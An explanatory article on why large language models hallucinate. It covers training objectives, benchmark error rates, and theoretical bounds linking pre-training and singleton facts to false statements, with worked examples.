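# Hallucination in large language models: how pre-training and fine-tuning cause it, and why alignment can cost general capability

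## What hallucination is and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to write one small piece of text at a time. When it presents a plausible false statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

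The prompt allowed the model to decline, but it gave a date every time. The three different dates also suggest that the model had no stored date, right or wrong. The same thing happens with longer answers. Asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles and dated them 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles sounded like machine learning theses. The real dissertation has a different title and dates from 2001.

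### What counts as a hallucination

Some hallucinations, called intrinsic, contradict the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The prompt itself shows that there is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. The wrong birthdays are extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict facts about the world, so readers can catch them only by looking outside the conversation. Most research on factual error concerns extrinsic hallucinations, because people rarely ask questions they can already answer.

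A model can repeat a falsehood from its training text or make one up. A model that tells a user that people use only a tenth of their brains is repeating a claim found on plenty of web pages. No web page is likely to give Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, so the model that gave those dates made them up. Both are hallucinations in the sense used here, but better training text would help with the brain myth and do little for the birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will still make some errors after pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, even if the training text contains no errors.

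Definitions vary enough between studies to affect the hallucination rates they report. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes logical contradictions along with factual errors and fabrications. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as output that neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in its context support, and excludes errors caused by faulty reasoning, failed searches, and stale or biased training data. Under that definition, the brain myth arguably doesn't count, since the model's training text supports it, and miscounting letters might not count either.

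### The training stages

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, developers feed the model a huge collection of documents and have it predict each next token from the tokens before it. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = average over training texts x of −log p̂(x)

Here p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token. If the document continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is 0.11 (using natural logarithms). If the model had given it 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce the average loss. Truth affects this process only indirectly, because the "right" token is whichever one appears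 in the document, and inaccurate documents count as much as accurate ones.

This stage produces the base model, which tends to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model has 70% confidence in each of 100 answers and about 70 are right, it is calibrated on those questions. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues use an older comparison with a weather forecaster to describe a weak and a strict standard of calibration. The weak standard is met if the average forecast matches the average frequency of rain. To meet the strict one, the forecaster must be right at every level of confidence, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

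Training a model to predict tokens can produce calibration because correcting a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text lowers the loss. Suppose a group of statements makes up 50% of the training text and the model gives the group a total probability of 60%. The part of the loss that depends on this split is 0.714. Scaling the group down to 50% would lower it to 0.693, so training tends to make this correction. Kalai and colleagues apply this argument to the group of texts whose probability lies above a fixed threshold. When the group's probability is scaled up or down, the slope of the loss equals the gap between the model's share and the true share, so at a minimum the gap is zero. This establishes only a fairly weak form of calibration, at one threshold, and it assumes that training has come close to a minimum.

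Calibration does not prevent hallucination. A model with no information about someone's birthday could spread its probability evenly over 365 days. Its confidence in each date, about 0.3%, would be exactly right, but if it named a date, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365. To avoid the error, it would have to abstain, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, or say something vaguer that it has grounds for.

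A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which covers all training after pre-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give, written by people or by another model. The loss is still cross-entropy, usually computed only on the answer tokens. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate the example answers in both content and style.

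Preference training comes next, and it uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second network that assigns each answer a score. They fit it so that a larger difference in score goes with a higher chance that a human judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. In the usual formula a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance. Then they train the language model to maximise

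average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the model after SFT. The second term penalises the model for moving away from that reference, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the model would tend to drift towards odd text that scores well only because the reward model is an imperfect approximation of human judgement.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each possible answer, take the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then average these logs using the new probabilities as weights. Say that on some birthday question the reference model gives a date half the time and declines half the time, and that after training the split is 90 to 10. The divergence is

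0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

Identical distributions would give zero. The measure isn't symmetric: computed from the old model's side, the same change comes to 0.51. Now suppose the reward model gives 1 point to a date and 0 to a refusal. The shift raises average reward by 0.4. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04 and the shift pays easily. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, and training would settle for a smaller move, to about 62% dates. (Pre-training involves the same quantity. The 0.02 of avoidable loss in the calibration example is the KL divergence between the true 50–50 split and the model's 60–40 one.)

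Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the reference model.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with a set of tests. The model writes an attempt, the program returns a reward, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Under this 0-or-1 reward, "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a wrong answer, which gives guessing an advantage. Some developers keep a KL penalty at this stage and others drop it. Developers also repeat and interleave the training stages, so the order described here is typical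 but not fixed.

### Counting errors

A model's reply to a factual question is right, wrong or an abstention, so its accuracy, error rate and abstention rate sum to one. Accuracy alone doesn't show how the remaining replies divide between errors and abstentions. In this table, the hypothetical models A and B have the same accuracy, but B gives six times as many wrong answers.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
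|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10% | 17% |
| B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| C | 90 | 8 | 2 | 8% | 80% |

The last two columns are both called "the hallucination rate", but they can rank models in opposite orders. Model C makes fewer false statements than model A, yet its rate in the last column is nearly five times as high. The last column describes what a model does when it lacks the answer. A user who wants to know how often a reply will be false needs the column before it.

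AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the narrower denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The overall score runs from −100 to 100, adding points for right answers, subtracting them for wrong ones and leaving abstentions neutral. On that version, VentureBeat reported, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 58%. As shares of all questions, those hallucination rates come to about 40% and 33%, a much smaller gap. Gemini's overall score was still slightly higher, 13 against 10, because it got more questions right.

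### Error rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new set has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy and the 600 already public, so its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. A grading model now marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Because partial answers are counted separately, the rates for the other three categories add up to slightly less than one.

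A different model leads each measure on the 1 November 2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

These rounded figures show how different the leading models are. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and a net score of 46, must be wrong on about 22% of all questions, or roughly 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it answers about 59% correctly and gets fewer than 5% wrong. It answers fewer questions than Claude Fable 5.1, and perhaps knows less, but makes under a quarter as many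 false statements. Gemini 4 Argon goes further in the same direction. Since it did not reach the top three on net score, its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

The top score of 54, up from 13 on the first version, probably reflects large progress. The scores aren't exactly comparable because the questions changed, but that change lowered most models' scores. Very low error rates on short factual questions are now possible if a model leaves many questions unanswered. The most accurate model still guesses wrong on more than a fifth of the questions.

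Short questions with one right answer are an easy test, however. HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests something closer to ordinary use. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, making each conversation three turns long. Outside coding, the tested model is instructed to cite sources in the text for its factual claims. An automated judge splits the replies into single claims, searches the web and reads the full text of the sources, including PDFs, where available. It then checks whether each cited source exists as described and whether it supports what the model attributes to it. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For coding, the judge looks for invented packages, imports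 and functions, and a reply containing any of these counts as a hallucination.

To save money, Fan and colleagues scored 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains, with up to five claims per reply, and all 200 in coding. They tested models from the second half of 2025. These are some of their hallucination rates, in per cent:

| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
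|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |

These numbers are shares of claims (or of replies, in coding), so they can't be compared with either of the rates from question benchmarks. A true sentence attached to the wrong paper fails the test, and so does a claim that its source supports only in part, so the 84% for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions is not the share of its sentences that were false. Half of the research questions start from deliberately obscure papers, with between 5 and 30 citations. On about 120 claims, the judge matched the human consensus 97% of the time on whether the source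 existed and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

Web search greatly helps models cite sources that exist, but it helps less with accurately reporting what those sources say. On research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from their search results. Search made results slightly worse in a couple of cases, such as Claude on coding and GPT-5.2 on legal questions.

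Hallucination rates rose over the course of a conversation in the three citation domains. On research questions, models later repeated between about 4% and 20% of the bad references from their first turn, depending on the model, which fits the explanation that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Rates fell in coding, probably because the requests became narrower. Within each family, larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones. Extra reasoning gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases was 46.4% without reasoning and 25.7% with the most reasoning, but it was lower at low effort than at medium effort. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. Longer reasoning came with longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

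Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, with 350 short questions, to find out when models decline to answer. Some questions were about things that do not exist, such as a fictitious mountain or a paper nobody wrote. Others were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting from a local gallery or the identifier of a paper with six citations. For artworks and papers, the questions about invented and real items followed the same templates, so that comparison is fairly well controlled. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to guess about the obscure real ones.

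Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented name leaves no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real name leaves just enough for a model to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the example of Kalai's birthday. Kalai is a real researcher whose name appears on many papers, few of which would mention his date of birth.

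## Why pre-training on true text still produces false statements

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, April 2026) gives the full proof that pre-training leads to some errors even when the training text has none. The paper also covers how tests reward guessing, but the proof concerns only pre-training.

It is hard to prove that pre-training on true text leads to false statements, because some language models never make one. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free training set. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of true text wouldn't err either, though Kalai and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that it would need a prohibitive amount of data. A theorem about hallucination has to allow for these exceptions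 and still apply to ordinary models.

### Judging statements with a model's own probabilities

The proof uses a simpler task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. All plausible texts are divided into a set V of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each set. The task is to label each item in a test as valid or as an error. Half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution p, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E.

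A language model can classify texts as valid or erroneous without further training, because it already gives every text x a probability p̂(x). If p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, x is labeled valid. Otherwise it is labeled an error. This threshold is sensible because 1/|E| is the probability of picking any particular false text at random from E, so a text above it is more likely to be produced by the model than by that random draw.

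Write err_iiv for the share of test items that this rule labels wrongly, and err for the share of the model's own output that is false. The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cut and the total that the training distribution gives to them. If |V|/|E| and δ are small, a model whose probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones must produce false ones, at roughly twice the rate at which it mislabels them. The factor of two makes sense because a classifier that knows nothing is wrong half the time, while a generator that knows nothing can be wrong nearly all the time.

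The proof treats false texts above and below the cut separately. Above it, the rule wrongly labels every false text as valid. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds that much to err_iiv. But each one also has a probability greater than 1/|E| under the model, so it adds more than twice as much to err. Together, the false texts above the cut add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

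Below the cut, the mistakes are the true texts that the rule labels as errors. Valid texts make up half the test, so twice this group's share of the test equals its total probability under p. Since p gives nothing to false texts, that total is simply p(below). The model's own total below the cut can't be smaller than p(below) − δ. Some of this probability sits on true texts, but there are at most |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so together they account for no more than |V|/|E|. The rest must sit on false texts:

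p̂(false, below) ≥ p(below) − δ − |V|/|E|

Adding the two parts gives the theorem. It also holds when the model answers a question in a prompt. The largest number of valid answers to any question then replaces |V|, and the smallest number of wrong answers to any question replaces |E|.

A small invented world illustrates the terms. It has 1,000 people, all equally likely to come up, and one plausible birthday sentence for each person and date, giving 1,000 true sentences and 364,000 false ones. "I don't know" is also valid, but it never appears in the training text. The cut is 1/364,000. Suppose a model has learned 500 of the birthdays and gives the true sentence for each its correct probability, 1/1,000. For each of the other 500 people, it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, so each sentence gets 1/365,000, just under the cut. The rule therefore labels 500 true sentences as errors. They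 make up a quarter of the test, so err_iiv is 0.25. The table compares this model with four others in the same world.

| Invented model | err_iiv | δ | Minimum error from the theorem | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows half, guesses the rest in proportion | 0.25 | 0 | 0.497 | 0.499 |
| Knows half, talks about those people 80% of the time | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| Knows half, recites only those | 0.25 | 0.5 | none | 0 |
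| Always "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 |
| Knows every birthday | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The models that recite or abstain avoid error, but only with a large δ. Their output differs greatly from the training text, in which all 1,000 people appear. In the rows where the theorem gives a minimum error, that minimum is within 0.002 of the actual error, so the bound is nearly tight for facts of this kind.

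### Why training keeps δ small

Cross-entropy training tends to shrink δ, by the earlier calibration argument. If the model gives the texts above the cut too much or too little total probability, rescaling that total lowers the loss, so further training can still improve a model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

This applies to the loss over the whole distribution of text, but developers only have a sample. A model that memorises a fixed sample, like the reciting model in the table, achieves the lowest possible loss on it but has a large δ. New text discourages memorising. The reciting model gives zero probability to any sentence it has not seen, so its loss becomes infinite on the first new sentence. The argument is therefore strongest when the model sees most documents only once or a few times, and weaker when it trains repeatedly on a small collection.

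A small δ is also a weak requirement. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, because no text is above the cut. Kalai and colleagues note that one could estimate δ by comparing the share of training texts above the cut with the share of the model's outputs above it. They don't report an estimate for a real model, and rely instead on evidence that pre-trained models, including GPT-4, satisfy related forms of calibration.

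In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, a model's errors come from fitting a distribution of text, so any method of fitting it would face the same bound, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. A particular architecture can add further errors. Some blame hallucination on autocomplete, because a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with something, but Kalai and colleagues reply that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

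### Facts with no pattern

The theorem turns a question about generation into one about classification, and no classifier could get arbitrary facts right. Kalai and colleagues define these as questions whose correct answers are random and independent of each other. Birthdays come close, since a thousand of them don't help predict the next person's, so a model can learn only the ones in its training text.

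A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, can estimate how much of the distribution the training text missed. The fraction of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once estimates the probability that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain. If 1,000 birthday statements include 200 about people who come up only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

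The estimate works because any item in the sample could have been the last one drawn. An item that appears exactly once would have been new if drawn last, because no other draw produced it. The share of such items therefore approximates the probability that the next draw will be new, since that draw is compared with only one more item. On average, the estimate exceeds the true missing probability by at most 1/N, where N is the sample size.

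For a language model, the corresponding quantity is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, not counting abstentions, divided by the number of training examples N. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* connects this rate to the Is-It-Valid test. Training can't depend on answers that never appear in the data, so we can treat those answers as if they were chosen after training, when the classifier's labels are already fixed. On these questions the classifier does no better than chance. A date it labels valid is probably wrong, and a date it labels an error may be the right one. The test weights these two kinds of mistake so that they count equally on average. The classifier's error on unseen questions is therefore half their total probability, and doubling it gives the full unseen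 probability, which sr estimates.

The resulting bound holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question c. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for random variation in the sample, and its constant 35 is 6 ln 300, about 34.2, rounded up.

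For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.0055. Suppose sr is 0.2 and δ is zero. With 100 million training examples, the sampling term is 0.0146 and the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million, the sampling term rises to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8%. Below about 330,000 examples the bound is negative and gives no information. The proof guarantees less when there is less training data, which doesn't mean that models trained on less data hallucinate less.

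Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound by describing a calibrated learner that nearly reaches the minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen, and on other questions it picks an answer at random, except that it abstains as often as the training distribution does. With 99% probability its error rate is at most

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

In the birthday case with 100 million examples, this is 20.1%. So for arbitrary facts, the singleton rate is roughly the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

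The learner that attains the theorem's upper bound has memorised every one-off fact and gets them all right, so the theorem does not imply that models get such facts wrong. The learner's errors fall on facts it never saw, and the number of one-off facts indicates how many of those there are. The percentages refer to statements, or to questions asked in the same proportions, and not to people. If a fifth of birthday statements concern somebody mentioned once, the share of people mentioned once may be much larger, since Einstein and other celebrities account for many statements each.

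The same learner shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. Suppose 30% of the answers to each birthday question in that text are "I don't know". The learner will give that answer 30% of the time, even for birthdays it has memorised, and will guess most of the time for those it hasn't. It has learned how often writers decline to answer, and this has little to do with which birthdays it has memorised. Adding more refusals would reduce errors by making the model decline more often on every question, including those it could answer correctly.

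### Errors that more facts would not fix

A model can hallucinate often even when the singleton rate is low. Country capitals fit the theory well, since they appear many times in any large corpus and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit less well. They often appear several times, because authors advertise their work on personal pages, CVs and publication servers, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how a neural network represents titles, since a database filled from the same training text would be more reliable. The theorem gives only a minimum hallucination rate, so this doesn't contradict it, but it does mean that missing facts are one cause among several.

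Some models make errors because they can't represent the pattern they need. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both beginnings end in "out of", so the model gives each ending the same probability in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

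The first theorem is no use here, because with one right answer and one wrong one, |V|/|E| equals 1 and cancels any gain. For questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

C is the smallest number of choices, and opt is the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of the given type can achieve. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the bound is 1/2. The bound doesn't include δ, so it holds even if the model is poorly calibrated.

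Letter counting is a current example of the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter before answering, and Kalai and colleagues report that it counts reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as they assume, the improvement comes from a better method rather than more knowledge.

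Other questions have answers that are too hard to compute. Suppose a prompt asks for the decryption of a message in a secure code, without the key. The training data may contain any number of coded messages paired with their correct decryptions, but no efficient method can tell a true decryption from a false one much better than chance. The preprint shows that a calibrated model which cannot break the code must answer wrongly with probability at least 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1), where |M| is the number of possible messages and β is the small advantage over chance that the security definition allows. With a million possible messages and β at 0.01, this minimum probability is about 99%. The model could avoid these errors by abstaining, but if the training text always gives the decryption, abstaining would raise δ.

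Unusual prompts cause errors too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and that some models get wrong. Real training text also contains mistakes, which a base model may copy. Kalai and colleagues don't model this copying formally because the mechanism is plain, and they note that post-training reduces some of the copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

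### How far the idealizations matter

Most of the theorem's simplifying assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact has only one wording, so a model never has to recognise "born on 3 July" and "celebrates her birthday on the third of July" as the same information. It also assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect more errors when any of these assumptions fails, so the theorem's lower bound on errors should still hold.

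Real facts are often connected, which violates the theorem's independence assumption. A graduation date narrows down a year of birth, and a person's other papers narrow down the subject of their thesis. A model that has learned these connections can sometimes answer a question that its training text never answered, and so do better than the singleton rate suggests. The proof treats the missing answers as if they were picked after training, which wouldn't be valid for such facts. The theorem is therefore most convincing for birthdays, identification numbers and similar details, and much less so for facts that a well-informed person could infer.

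Under this definition, a long biography with one wrong date is as much an error as a wholly invented one, so the theorem doesn't estimate how many false sentences a reader will see. The error rate, err, applies to answers sampled at the probabilities the model gives them. Developers often sample in ways that favour the most likely answers, which changes the output distribution and can make it less calibrated. If the model doesn't know a birthday, this would only make it give the same wrong date more consistently.

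The largest gap in the evidence is that neither version of the paper measures the singleton rate for a real pre-training corpus. The 20% rate is only an illustration. Measuring the real rate would be hard, because one would have to find every statement of each fact, however it is worded, across trillions of words.

### A test with film facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in a setting small enough to count everything. They started from an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 and which doesn't include prompts or abstentions. In that version, the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate, which Miao and Kearns call the monofact rate, minus miscalibration and some small terms.

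One experiment used 20,000 film facts from IMDb, each a sequence of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers repeated each fact a random number of times, then drew 5,000 training examples from the enlarged set. They varied the singleton rate by changing the distribution of repetitions. Pareto and Zipf distributions, where a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely, produced a wide range of rates, while Gaussian and Poisson distributions produced a much narrower one. The researchers then trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, and generated 5,000 new sequences with each model. They counted any sequence that wasn't among the 20,000 true facts as a hallucination.

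Hallucination rates rose and fell with singleton rates, as the theorem predicts. But this comparison doesn't isolate the singleton rate, since miscalibration also tended to be lower where the singleton rate was lower. (Their measure of miscalibration groups statements by the probability the model gives them and compares the model's total with the true total in every group, so it is more demanding than δ, which looks at a single cut.)

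To separate the effect of miscalibration from that of the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns changed the model after training. For some of the training examples, they added one to the model's counts for the first item and for each transition between items, as though it had been trained on those examples once more. The training data stayed the same, so the singleton rate did too, but miscalibration rose and hallucination fell. They report that repeating even a small fraction of the examples could reduce hallucination substantially, and suggest that developers, who usually remove duplicates from training data aggressively, might put some back.

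Kalai and colleagues describe this work as largely corroborating their account. That seems fair for the direction of both effects, but bigram models are poorly suited to estimating their size. After a bigram model generates "Science Fiction", it picks a year from all the science-fiction films it has seen, regardless of which film it named. It will get years wrong even for films that appear dozens of times, for the same reason that a trigram model confuses "her mind" with "his mind". The experiment's hallucination rate therefore combines errors about unseen facts with errors that occur because the model is too simple to keep the parts of a seen fact together. Miao and Kearns found that models using longer contexts hallucinated less, other things being equal, but the relationships stayed the same.

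They also report that the link between singleton rates and hallucination persists in large language models when the facts are in the prompt. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to bigrams, but this result doesn't test pre-training, where a model has to store facts in its parameters.

The improvement from repeating examples resembles the second row of the birthday table, where the model has learned half the birthdays but 80% of its output is about them. This raises δ from 0 to 0.3 and lowers the error from about 50% to about 20%. The model makes fewer errors without learning any new birthdays, because it more often produces the ones it has already learned. Its output also becomes less varied, and the hallucination rate alone wouldn't show this.

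### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) calls hallucination an innate limitation of large language models. Kalai and colleagues hold that it is inevitable only for base models, and they reject reading the theorems above as support for the broader claim. As a counterexample, they describe a system that anybody could build and that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in its database, does well-formed arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

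The disagreement is largely about whether a system may abstain. If it must answer every question, it will get some wrong, because some answers are missing from its data and others can't practically be computed. If it may abstain, it can avoid false statements in both cases. I find the reply logically convincing but of limited practical use, since hardly anyone would want the database and calculator as an assistant. It is harder to build a model that abstains when it lacks an answer and remains broadly useful otherwise. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is a sign of progress on this kind of abstention, at least for short questions.

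Abstaining does make a model less calibrated in the sense used here. By the first theorem, a model that never errs on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, so its output can't match the distribution of its training text. Its confidence can still be reliable. For example, a model could be right on 90% of the answers in which it has 90% confidence and decline whenever its confidence is lower. It could still have a large δ, because its training text states birthdays that it would decline to give.

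Two other theoretical papers, *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025), study a trade-off between validity, meaning that a model produces no invalid statements, and breadth, meaning that it can produce the full range of valid ones. Kalai and colleagues summarise the results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range, a failure researchers call mode collapse.

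The birthday world is a small example of the same trade-off. The model that recites only the 500 birthdays it knows is always right, but it can never state the other 500. To state those as well, it has to give some probability to dates it can't check, and nearly all of them are wrong. The lost breadth matters little when someone asks for a single date and the model declines, since a guess would almost certainly have been wrong. It matters more in open-ended writing, because a model that keeps to statements it has already seen can't produce the many new sentences that would have been true.

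## How facts are stored and why recall fails

The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a model is asked which famous band first played there and names a different one, either training left no usable trace of the fact in the model's parameters, or the parameters hold the fact but the question fails to bring it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, calls the first an encoding failure and the second a recall failure.

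The ideal learner in the pre-training theorems stores every fact it is trained on and can always produce it. Real models fail to store some facts and fail to recall others they have stored, and the two failures look identical to a user.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part then processes every position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argue that the feed-forward parts, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters, work as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, each one computes

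FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the vector at the current position. The layer first compares x with every row of the matrix K. These rows are the keys, and a close match gives a large number. The function f typically sets negative numbers to zero. Each remaining number then becomes the weight on the matching row of V, called a value, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. So when the text so far fits a key, the layer adds that key's value to its output, which makes certain next tokens more likely.

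Geva and colleagues studied what activates the keys in a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to subjects, such as television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the actual next token of its key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

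A fact is probably spread across more than one key and value. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in the layer. Many facts therefore share the same parameters, which is one reason new facts can interfere with old ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, later tested more directly where models store facts. They fine-tuned a small model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. The model learned 94% of the new facts when they updated only the feed-forward parameters, but 1% when they updated only the attention parameters. This is good evidence that models normally store facts in the feed-forward layers, though other parts of the network can store them instead. Allen-Zhu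 and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models without feed-forward layers could store nearly as much, given enough training.

### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so a model could not work out one from another and the amount of information was known exactly. Specifying one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. A birth date, drawn from 67,200 possibilities, takes 16 bits, and a university, drawn from 300, takes about 8. All five attributes together take about 47 bits per person.

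Allen-Zhu and Li used a trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must store. After enough training, this minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes. At that rate, storing one person's five attributes takes about 23 parameters, and a birthday without the year takes about four. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain combined.

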